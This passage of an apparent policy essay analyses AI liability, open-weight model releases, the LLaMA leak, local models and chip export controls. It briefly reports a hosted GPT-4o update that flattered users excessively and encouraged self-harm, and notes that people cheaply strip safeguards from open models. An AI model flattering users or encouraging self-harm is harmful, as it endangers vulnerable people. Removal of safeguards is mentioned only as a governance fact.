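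The Fifth Circuit's ruling would help such a network much less. A smart contract that pays contributors could be unalterable, but training also requires people to choose data, correct faults and exclude computers that return bad results. These people can change or stop the run, and a court that can reach them can order them to. Nobody can withdraw every copy of the weights once the network publishes them, but a plaintiff could still sue the people who trained and released the model. The owners of large computing facilities could also refuse to take part, as Ethermine did.

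Securities law gives any project that sells tokens a reason to disperse control, whether it trains a language model or lends money, because doing so can help keep the token from counting as a security. If an AI network hands control to its token holders, that alone does not show that its founders feared liability for injuries caused by the model.

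## What the 2023 LLaMA leak showed about controlling AI models

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. In Meta's own tests, the largest version, with 65 billion parameters, was competitive with the best models of the time, and a version with 13 billion beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Anyone could download the code for running LLaMA, but Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta had no technical means of stopping those researchers from passing the weights on.

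This arrangement lasted a week. On 3 March somebody posted a link to the weights on the anonymous message board 4chan, and the weights soon spread through several BitTorrent downloads, as CyberScoop reported. The same day, a user of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page there.

### What the takedown requests achieved

Meta responded with copyright claims. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, to remove copies of LLaMA. In one case, osanseviero's *Legal issue(s)* announced the request on the site and invited Meta and the uploader to reply in public. Hugging Face removed the copies. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice against llama-dl, a program that fetched the weights from another site. The notice named one repository, or project folder, but alleged that most of the copies other users had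 made of it also infringed. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

Both websites complied within days, but the weights remained easy to find. llama-dl contained instructions for fetching the weights, not the weights themselves, so removing 403 copies of it left the files available. The files were shared over BitTorrent, which had no operator to notify. In June, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) complained to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that anyone in the world could obtain the full model "without monitoring or oversight".

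The requests had more effect on people who wanted to stay within the law. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Stanford researchers who had trained a derivative model called Alpaca held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) expect more generally that removing a model from the main platforms significantly hinders many casual wrongdoers, but that a motivated person can find a copy somebody else kept. Without download counts from before and after the requests, it is hard to say how much they hindered access to LLaMA.

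Meta also claimed copyright in LLaMA's weights, but critics argued that nobody could own numbers that a computer had calculated from publicly available text. If the critics are right, a developer has even less power over leaked weights than a record company has over a leaked song. Meta soon had less need for that power, because in July it published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

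Meta had tried to limit LLaMA's distribution and somebody else defeated the limits, so the leak was not an attempt to escape liability. But it raised the question of who is responsible for a leak. The senators wrote that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated", given how weakly it was protected. A plaintiff alleging negligence could make the same argument. The senators also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model through Meta's own servers, which would have kept the weights under its control. Liability for foreseeable leaks would therefore push a cautious developer towards hosting its model instead of distributing the weights.

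### Four stages with different costs

Creating LLaMA took a large company, but copying it cost almost nothing. There are four distinct activities to consider: training a base model (the general-purpose model on which others build), copying its weights, modifying it, and running it as a service for many users.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November 2026 (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model came first among open-weight models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, a ranking based on how well AI agents handle real users' tasks, according to 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026). Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, or 1.4 terabytes if rounded to four bits. Moonshot also hosts the model itself, and charges $2 per million tokens,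 or word fragments, for text that users send and $10 for text that they receive, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum.

| Stage | Cost in 2025 or 2026 | Who can do it | Profit motive | Willingness to share | Who could be sued or ordered to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a base model | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model | A few wealthy companies, and governments | Usually strong | Low for methods and data; some publish weights | The developer |
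| Copying the weights | No fee; at least 1.4 terabytes of storage for K3.1 Pro | Anyone with the storage and a fast connection | Usually none | High | Model-sharing platforms and known uploaders; rarely BitTorrent users |
| Modifying the model | Sometimes minutes of work to strip safeguards; cheap rented computers for further training of small models | Thousands of people at least | Mixed | High | Modifiers who use their names; platforms that carry the derivative model |
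| Running it for many users | Data-centre hardware; customers pay $2 and $10 per million tokens for K3.1 Pro | Companies that own or rent such hardware | Strong | Open to anyone who pays | The service provider and its cloud company |

The four assumptions that Giblin thought failed for file-sharing software (physical limits, high costs, a profit motive and secrecy) still largely hold for training AI models. Training requires chips, buildings and electricity, however the software is written. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Investors who spend that much generally want a return, so developers have little reason to share their methods with competitors.

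A business of this kind can also stop at several points during development. Giblin quotes Paul Ganley, who observed that research, design, manufacture and testing all restrain a company, because it will not spend heavily on a product it cannot lawfully sell. Model training has similar stages. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the data for K3.1 Pro because it intended to publish the weights, and the model's score on the company's own hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81.0%.

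Copying fits none of the four assumptions. It needs no factory or business plan, and the person who copies a file has no secret to protect. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports more than three million downloads a month of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face alone. Some of these are presumably repeat downloads, but there are still far too many copies for anyone to trace. The paper contrasts this with an April 2025 update to the hosted model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone.

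Open-weight models also mostly resemble file-sharing software in how people modify them. Meta (2024) counted over 600 derivative models on Hugging Face within a week of publishing Llama 3. Casper and colleagues refer to thousands of open-weight text models that people have trained specifically to disable safeguards. But hardware again limits who can modify larger models. Training K3.1 Pro further requires enough memory to load it, which most of the hobbyists who alter smaller models don't have.

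Running a model for many users is like a physical industry in that it takes expensive hardware and therefore paying customers, but it involves little secrecy. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, includes the commands for starting a server with the free program vLLM, so any company with suitable hardware can offer the same model. If a court shuts down one provider, the others stay in business. But each of them has customers and machines, and most have an address, so plaintiffs can find them, unlike the people who shared LLaMA.

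### Whether the law can reach local models

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, argues that models running on users' own computers defeat both technical and legal controls, because both are designed for AI that runs in large data centres. A user who controls the code can remove the safeguards, and a regulator cannot see the model running. Moody (2026), in *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder*, raises the same concern about copyright.

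Sokhansanj explains how large models can run on small machines. Rounding the weights to fewer bits reduces the memory they need, usually with some loss of quality. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, which gives the small model some of the same abilities. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did this in 2025 by training smaller models from Meta and Alibaba on answers from its R1 model.

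In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) thinks governments could still ban a dangerous open-weight model. He opposes a general ban on open models but would prohibit those that fail a safety assessment. He argues that to use a banned model, people would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He expects the model to survive underground but not to appeal to ordinary companies. He also quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who disagrees and expects a ban to stop only law-abiding Americans because published weights spread around the world "in minutes".

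The LLaMA leak is a counterexample to part of MacCarthy's argument, because people could get the weights without Hugging Face. His argument about servers is stronger, but it depends on how much hardware a useful model requires.

The strongest open-weight models need a great deal of memory. It would take 44 consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each just to hold K3.1 Pro at four bits per parameter. A data-centre server with eight 192-gigabyte chips has 1,536 gigabytes, which is barely enough for one copy. 问舟 concludes that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has practically no chance of running the model. Martindale (2026), in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*, made a similar point about using K3.1 Pro's predecessor at scale. Somebody who sends Moonshot 100,000 tokens a day and receives 20,000 pays about $12 a month. Few people would buy a server to avoid that bill, so nearly everyone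 who uses such a model will depend on a company that a government can identify.

A determined user can get round this, because K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token. The rest can stay in ordinary memory, which is cheaper than the memory on graphics cards. At four bits each, the active parameters come to 52 gigabytes, so a machine that reads 400 gigabytes a second from memory could produce at most seven or eight tokens a second. That might be enough for one patient person with an expensive workstation, or for a criminal group, but not for a service with thousands of customers.

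Smaller models fit Sokhansanj's description much better. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA takes up 6.5 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, which a laptop can hold. Within a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released llama.cpp, free software for running LLaMA. By the same calculation, gpt-oss-120b needs about 60 gigabytes, which a well-equipped desktop computer can hold. On a test relevant to biological weapons, that model nearly matched OpenAI's best model. If a small model is good enough to help with a particular crime, controlling data centres will not prevent its use. How often this happens is uncertain. Sokhansanj acknowledges that misuse of local models is hard to trace and that most of the evidence comes from research on hosted ones.

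MacCarthy is therefore probably right about ordinary users of the largest models, and Sokhansanj about determined users of smaller ones. Sokhansanj's argument may grow stronger as distillation improves small models and personal computers gain memory. Foreign providers are another gap in any American ban. MacCarthy considers offshore facilities the real enforcement problem and proposes cooperating with China to deal with them. Pressure on platforms can also encourage projects to spread across several hosts. After a legal notice from Meta, a project called Heretic removed its Llama derivatives but set up a mirror site in Germany and began working to avoid depending on any single host, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*.

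Neither argument removes the first stage. Sokhansanj accepts that training the most advanced models may still require massive data centres, and the small models that run on laptops are mostly built on work by companies such as Meta and Alibaba. A distiller can copy some of a hosted model's abilities without its weights, but somebody must first have trained that model and offered it to users. Theft of model weights would remove the developer's choice about release, though as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case. Pooled training over the internet could remove the need for a wealthy developer if it ever produced comparable models.

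Until then, people can spread the use of a powerful model only after a well-funded developer has trained it and, in nearly every case, chosen to release it. Meta, for example, published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026, but it intends to keep the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

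## Who releases model weights and why, 2022 to 2026

In May 2022 Google described Imagen, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, but withheld it because people might misuse it. That August Stability AI, a London start-up, published the weights of a similar program, Stable Diffusion. A start-up has much less to lose in court than Google, so the contrast fits the theory of judgment-proof firms. But an unknown company also needs attention far more than Google does. Many later release decisions also have both a possible legal explanation and a possible commercial one.

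### The release record

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives the dates of the main open releases since Meta's LLaMA. The research group Epoch AI records which models customers can use only through an API, the interface to a hosted model. The table also lists each developer's stated reasons and the main legal claims or threats against it.

| Developer and home | What it published and what it kept closed | Main revenue | Stated reason | Legal exposure |
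|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability AI, London | Stable Diffusion open from August 2022 | Paid image services and licences | Giving everyone access to image generation | Getty Images and a group of artists sued in early 2023 |
| Meta, California | Llama 2 (July 2023) to Llama 4 (April 2025) open; Muse Spark closed in April 2026, with an open version in October | Advertising | Independence from rivals' platforms; later, safety concerns about its strongest models | Authors sued in July 2023 |
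| Mistral, Paris | Mistral 7B open in September 2023; Mistral Large closed in February 2024; Large 3 open in December 2025 | Paid access and business contracts | Fighting censorship and bias | No major case when it first published weights |
| OpenAI, California | gpt-oss open in August 2025; GPT-5 closed two days later | Subscriptions and paid access | Spreading American, "democratic" AI | Authors and newspapers sued from 2023; more than 50 consumer harm and death cases by September 2026 |
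| DeepSeek, Hangzhou | V2 (May 2024), V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) open | Paid access; a hedge fund finances it | Attracting talent and respect | Few assets within reach of American courts |
| Alibaba, Hangzhou | Qwen3 family open from April 2025; Qwen3-Max (September 2025) and Qwen4-Max (November 2026) closed | Online retail and cloud computing | Bringing customers to its cloud | Shares trade in New York; settled an American investors' suit in 2024 |
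| Moonshot, Beijing | Kimi K2 (July 2025) to K3.1 Pro (November 2026) open | Subscriptions and paid access | Reputation and outside help with the software | American threats of sanctions in July 2026 |
| Anthropic, California | No open models | Subscriptions and paid access | Nobody can monitor or withdraw published weights | $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025 |

### Stated and commercial motives

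Meta's original reasons for openness were commercial. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving Llama away cost it little. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform, as Meta had depended on Apple's. A year later Meta delayed Behemoth, its largest Llama model, and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models, as AI Frontiers reported. The concern may be sincere, because models had become more capable, but Meta's retreat fits equally well with AI Frontiers' prediction that only companies with another lucrative business would give away such expensive models, and perhaps only for a time.

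OpenAI presented gpt-oss as a way to "expand democratic AI rails", in a statement quoted by the blog Awesome Capital (2025). Chinese competition better explains the timing of the release. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, and 11 days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source. OpenAI's commercial interest also helps explain its choice of model. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and GPT-5 scores 150. A free model that far behind was unlikely to take many customers from the paid one. If OpenAI had only wanted to spread American AI, publishing GPT-5 would have done more, though at greater risk.

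Mistral said in 2023 that community development was the surest way to fight censorship and bias. Five months later it withheld the weights of Mistral Large and sold access to the model, partly through Microsoft. Its need for revenue explains that decision much better than its stated principles do.

Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of Qwen3-Max in 2025 is also hard to explain by danger. The model scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, while an open Qwen model that Alibaba had published two months earlier scored 146. Epoch AI's rough estimates imply that Qwen3-Max took about three times as much computation to train, which gave Alibaba more reason to charge for it. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had also launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights.

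DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that a closed model gives only a temporary lead, while openness attracts talented staff and earns respect. A Moonshot engineer wrote a year later that the company had published Kimi K2 first of all to gain recognition. These reasons are believable because they are self-interested. Open weights also help Chinese developers win foreign customers who will not send their data to China. Those customers can run the models on other hardware, which saves the developers some of the scarce chips they would need to host them.

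None of these developers cites avoiding liability as a reason for releasing weights, but they would be unlikely to admit it if it were one. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Z.AI, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, and the social enterprise Concordia AI warn that people can distribute modified models "beyond any central point that can take accountability". They recommend more cautious limits before release.

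Keeping weights closed is consistent with both Anthropic's stated reason and its commercial interest, since it sells access to hosted models. Its record doesn't show which matters more.

### Whether exposed developers publish more

In Epoch AI's table, which runs to about May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, all American, kept their strongest models closed. Among the Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI published the weights of their leading models, while Alibaba kept its own closed. This is the opposite of what one would expect if liability drove openness, since developers with large assets within reach of American courts would then publish more than others.

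Nine companies are a small sample. If three of them were chosen at random to be the open ones, all three would be Chinese about 5% of the time (4 of 84 combinations). This calculation assumes that the companies decide independently, but they watch and imitate one another. Differences in chip supply, government policy or foreign customers' trust could also produce the pattern without any effect from liability.

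Alibaba shares many of those conditions with the other Chinese developers, but American plaintiffs can reach it more easily. In 2024 it agreed to pay $433.5 million to settle the American investors' suit. Alibaba is the most exposed of the four Chinese companies and the one that keeps its strongest models closed, as one would expect if liability discourages publication. But it also has a large cloud business through which it can sell closed models, and one company's example is not enough to tell whether legal exposure or the cloud business explains its choice.

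Comparing two models from the same company removes many of these differences. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and released GPT-5 as a closed model two days later, while facing the same plaintiffs and courts. Google likewise publishes the weights of its Gemma models but keeps the more capable Gemini closed. A company's overall exposure to liability cannot explain why it treats its models differently. A stronger model might expose the company to larger claims, but fear of liability would then be a reason to keep that model closed.

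Amazon is an exception to the pattern among large American companies. It has enormous assets that American courts can reach, yet on 1 December 2026 it published the weights of Ergo, which became the leading American open-weight model. Amazon rents out computers that customers can use to run such models, so it can profit from Ergo without charging for the weights.

### Whether releases followed legal threats

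A lawsuit gives a developer a reason to publish weights only if publishing would reduce the developer's potential liability. Many of the early suits against AI developers concerned the copying of books, pictures or articles for training. That copying happens before a developer decides whether to publish, so publishing wouldn't reduce liability for it, and might add a claim that the weights themselves contain copies.

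Three authors sued Meta on 7 July 2023, and Meta published Llama 2 eleven days later. Meta had probably prepared the release well before the suit, and publishing the model did nothing to reduce the plaintiffs' claims, so the timing is only weak evidence that liability encourages openness. Stability AI published Stable Diffusion before Getty and the artists sued, and it continued to publish image models afterwards.

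Injury suits are a better test of whether liability encourages open releases, because a company that does not host its users' conversations knows less about what they plan. OpenAI published gpt-oss three weeks before the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, filed the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI. A year later, after dozens of suits, the company's strongest models were still closed. Meta's and Amazon's open releases in late 2026 came after these suits, so a legal motive is possible. But they also followed the success of Kimi K3 and an industry campaign for American open models.

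Publishing weights would also protect a model from an order to switch it off. In June 2026 the American government restricted access to two Anthropic models by users' nationality. The Next Web reports that Anthropic could not practically enforce the restriction on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. This gave Anthropic a legal reason to decentralise, but the company objected to the order and kept its later Fable models closed.

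### Evidence that liability closes weights

There is also little direct evidence for the opposite claim, that liability makes developers keep their weights closed. AI Frontiers argues that uncertain liability favours closed developers because they control how people use their models. It adds that many US state rules and proposals exempt models that are cheap or need little computation. A developer whose open model outgrows the exemption suddenly faces unclear obligations, and the emerging standard of reasonable care is based mostly on closed companies' practices. The argument is plausible, but AI Frontiers names no company that withheld weights on its lawyers' advice.

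Developers usually give reasons other than liability for withholding models or details about them. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" of March 2023 cited competition and safety as reasons for revealing little about the model. Meta blamed regulation when it withheld some models from Europe. Legal advice is normally confidential, so it could have influenced many of these decisions without any public record.

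Lawsuits may have had a stronger effect on what developers reveal about training data. Meta's paper on LLaMA named Books3, a collection of books, as a source of training data, and the writers who sued Meta in July 2023 relied on that disclosure. The paper on Llama 2, published later that month, described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Competition could also explain the change. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that a leading definition of open source requires. A developer worried about copyright claims can publish its weights and still withhold the evidence plaintiffs need most.

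Exposure to liability may also affect how carefully a developer tests a model before publishing it. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that OpenAI deliberately trained the model to perform malicious tasks, then concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than those already available. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

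This difference fits Shavell's theory that injurers with more to lose take more care. A record of thorough testing is especially useful to a company that expects negligence suits in America. But OpenAI already had an internal policy on dangerous capabilities, and Moonshot, which is less exposed to liability, also took precautions with K3.1 Pro's training data. So liability is only one possible reason for the extra tests.

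### The July 2026 dispute over open weights

Some American officials wanted to restrict Chinese open-weight models well before Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department had considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List in 2025, which would have effectively cut off American access without a licence. The White House had also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

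That order would have made American hosts gatekeepers, because a plaintiff can sue a cloud company in Virginia much more easily than a developer in Beijing. Hosts might have charged more or dropped the models. Officials who opposed regulation stopped the order and the other proposals, so the idea remains untested.

K3 revived the dispute because it approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with Chinese makers of open models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of stealing technology by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, not of injuring users. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility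 of sanctions the same day.

Security was the other concern, though Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that British and American government testers found K3 significantly weaker than other frontier models at cyberattacks.

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other signatories published a letter defending open weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google had signed by 27 July, according to Axios (2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*). By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

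Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without training their own, let customers avoid depending on a single provider, and let defenders against cyberattacks use models as capable as the attackers'. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but they oppose prohibition and warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas".

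The letter does not mention liability for harm, but this omission is only weak evidence about the signatories' motives. Many of them had an obvious commercial interest in open models. Shepard (2026) points out in Fortune that wider use of open models could increase Nvidia's chip sales, and cloud companies can rent out the computers that run them. OpenAI, which mostly sells closed models, had less to gain, but its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists the day before the letter that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026).

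Anthropic did not sign. In a post Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever having sought a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals. He wanted tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

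Amodei also disputed the letter's assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while protecting a population could take years. He thought testers should settle such questions before release. Compulsory testing could still burden open developers more if testers considered how easily users can remove a model's safeguards.

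Others described Anthropic's lobbying less favourably. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI and Anthropic, both planning to go public, had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. A source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies had approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. The source named no company, and Amodei could support other measures against Chinese developers and still truthfully deny seeking a ban on open weights.

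The Trump administration has backed away from stricter rules for now. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration's new framework lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. It therefore treats open developers more lightly, but a voluntary review is too small a burden to give a company much reason to publish its weights.

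### The gap between open and closed models

The claim that liability pushes AI beyond the law's reach also requires capable systems to end up in dispersed form. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

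Open models' lag behind closed ones grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. At release, the lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 for K3.1 Pro on 4 November. These figures show no steady trend, although lawsuits against developers multiplied over the period. Liability could still have influenced individual releases, because the lag also depends on how quickly closed models improve.

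Other measurements mostly give a longer lag. Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 leads the open models in cyber capabilities but only matches closed models from six to seven months earlier.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones, possibly because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes a model look more capable than it is. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true gap is wider.

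If these lags persist, many dangerous abilities that first appear in a hosted model will be available in a downloadable one within a year, but the strongest systems will stay with companies that a court can identify. Whether the lags persist may depend mainly on money. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term future of open models as a question of economics more than ability. If developers cannot earn enough from models they give away, the lags could grow even if the law exempted those developers from liability.

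## Chip export controls and where Chinese developers found computing power, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of the fastest AI chips to China. Chinese developers have had four years to find other ways to train models, so their record shows where AI work moves when a government makes the usual way of doing it much harder.

### What a ban can show about damages

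Chip controls and liability both act on a small number of companies, since few firms design advanced AI chips and few developers can use thousands of them at once. Controls prohibit a sale before anyone is harmed, whereas liability imposes damages afterwards. A developer that expects to pay damages can buy insurance or take more care, but neither helps a developer whose supplier cannot get an export licence.

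Liability threatens only the assets that a court can reach. Export controls directly reduce the profit from training at home, and they affect even judgment-proof developers, who need chips as much as rich developers do.

The export controls are poor evidence of whether liability would motivate developers to decentralise. A developer trying to avoid damages benefits if nobody can tell who is responsible for a model, whereas a Chinese laboratory that lacks chips can train under its own name once it finds some. The controls are better evidence of whether decentralised training is practical, because they gave Chinese developers a strong reason to try every substitute, including pooling other people's computers. If serious developers rejected pooling when they could not buy chips, the risk of a lawsuit is unlikely to make it attractive.

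### The rules from 2022 to January 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, issued a rule in October 2022 requiring a licence to send China advanced chips, computers containing them, or equipment for making such chips. BIS wanted to limit China's military modernisation, weapons design and mass surveillance. Compensating injured people was not one of its aims. The chip restrictions applied only to chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with one another. Nvidia responded by lawfully selling China the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly.

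In October 2023 BIS closed that gap by judging chips mainly on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the main limit of 4,800.

Under the 2023 rule, a business anywhere in the world also needed a licence if its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites credible reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. Superfund had let parent companies use subsidiaries to avoid liability, but the chip rule treated subsidiaries according to where their parent was based. It still left a large gap because it covered who received the chips but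 not who used them remotely. A Malaysian company could buy them and let a Chinese customer use them over the internet.

BIS published the *Framework*, usually called the diffusion rule, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with an exception for companies from 18 close partners of the United States. Most other countries could each receive chips with a combined TPP of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s, by the end of 2027, although approved data centres could have many more. Companies that used the exception had to promise not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP.

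Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI diffusion rule. On 13 May, BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Chinese developers could therefore keep renting computing power.

The Trump administration then relaxed the ban on direct sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge applications to export certain chips to China. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a supplier can ship no more than half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it ships to American users, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users.

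| Date | Main change | Route it left open |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence for advanced chips sent to China | Chips with slower connections, such as the H800 |
| October 2023 | Licence for those chips too, and for Chinese-owned companies anywhere | Renting chips that foreign companies own |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing, with a control on unpublished model weights | Publishing the weights |
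| May 2025 | BIS abandons the January rule | Renting abroad |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case sales to China, up to half the American volume | Renting abroad |
| November 2026 | Licence for chips that serve large Chinese customers remotely | Renting below a threshold |

### The exclusion for published weights

The diffusion rule also required developers to get a licence before exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and BIS intended to refuse most applications. It reasoned that a terrorist group that obtained the weights once could keep the model's abilities permanently. A developer that published the same weights needed no licence, even though such a group could then download them.

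BIS described the exclusion of open-weight models as its general practice and cited a July 2024 government report on their risks and benefits. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because copies of smaller models were already stored around the world, so controlling them would have been pointless. The few developers that had used that much computation by January 2025 kept their weights closed, so the exclusion covered mostly hypothetical models at that time.

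The rule would still have given some developers a reason to publish their models' weights. An American company that wanted to run a very large closed model on servers in Brazil would have needed a licence that BIS was likely to refuse, but if it published the weights, any Brazilian company could run the model. The control also covered closed models trained abroad on chips made with American technology, so a Chinese developer could also have escaped it by publishing the weights.

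This incentive was probably weak. The American company could have served Brazilian customers from servers at home, because the rule placed no new limits on use over the internet. It could also have used an exception to store the weights in a partner country. Publishing them would have let competitors sell the same model, which is worse for the company than applying for a licence. BIS dropped the rule before anyone had to comply, so it could only have caused a release by a developer who expected it to take effect. The rule still shows that a regulator can favour dispersed models without meaning to encourage dispersal.

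### Stockpiles, Chinese chips and cheaper training

Chinese companies bought what chips they could while it was legal. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, $4 billion of it for delivery in 2024. Most of these chips were not yet due when the October 2023 rule banned their export to China. Tencent said in November that it had enough chips for at least a couple more generations of its main model. Fear of tighter rules probably made the companies' orders larger, but technology companies around the world were also buying chips after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

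Domestic chips helped less. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The Financial Times reported in August that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, then gone back to Nvidia's for training while still using Huawei's to run models.

DeepSeek also became the best-known example of efficient training. Its technical report for V3, published in December 2024, describes a run on 2,048 H800s that took 2.79 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. DeepSeek's engineers rewrote much of the software to work around the H800's slow connections. This suggests that the controls influenced at least part of the design, though DeepSeek would have benefited from cheaper training anyway.

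Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, treats R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, as proof that export controls alone cannot prevent the development of highly capable models. But Nvidia had sold the H800 lawfully for months, so R1 is better evidence of a gap in the 2022 rule than evidence that a stricter rule would have failed.

Chinese developers still commonly respond to chip controls by improving efficiency. On 23 November 2026 Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). If cheaper methods spread, smaller organisations will be able to train useful models. So far, well-known companies with their own clusters have been the main users of these methods.

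Some chips reached China illegally. Gomes cites an American case against one network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The total smuggled by all networks is unknown.

### Renting in third countries

Other Chinese developers used chips in data centres abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. If each server had the usual eight chips, the company was using about 2,400.

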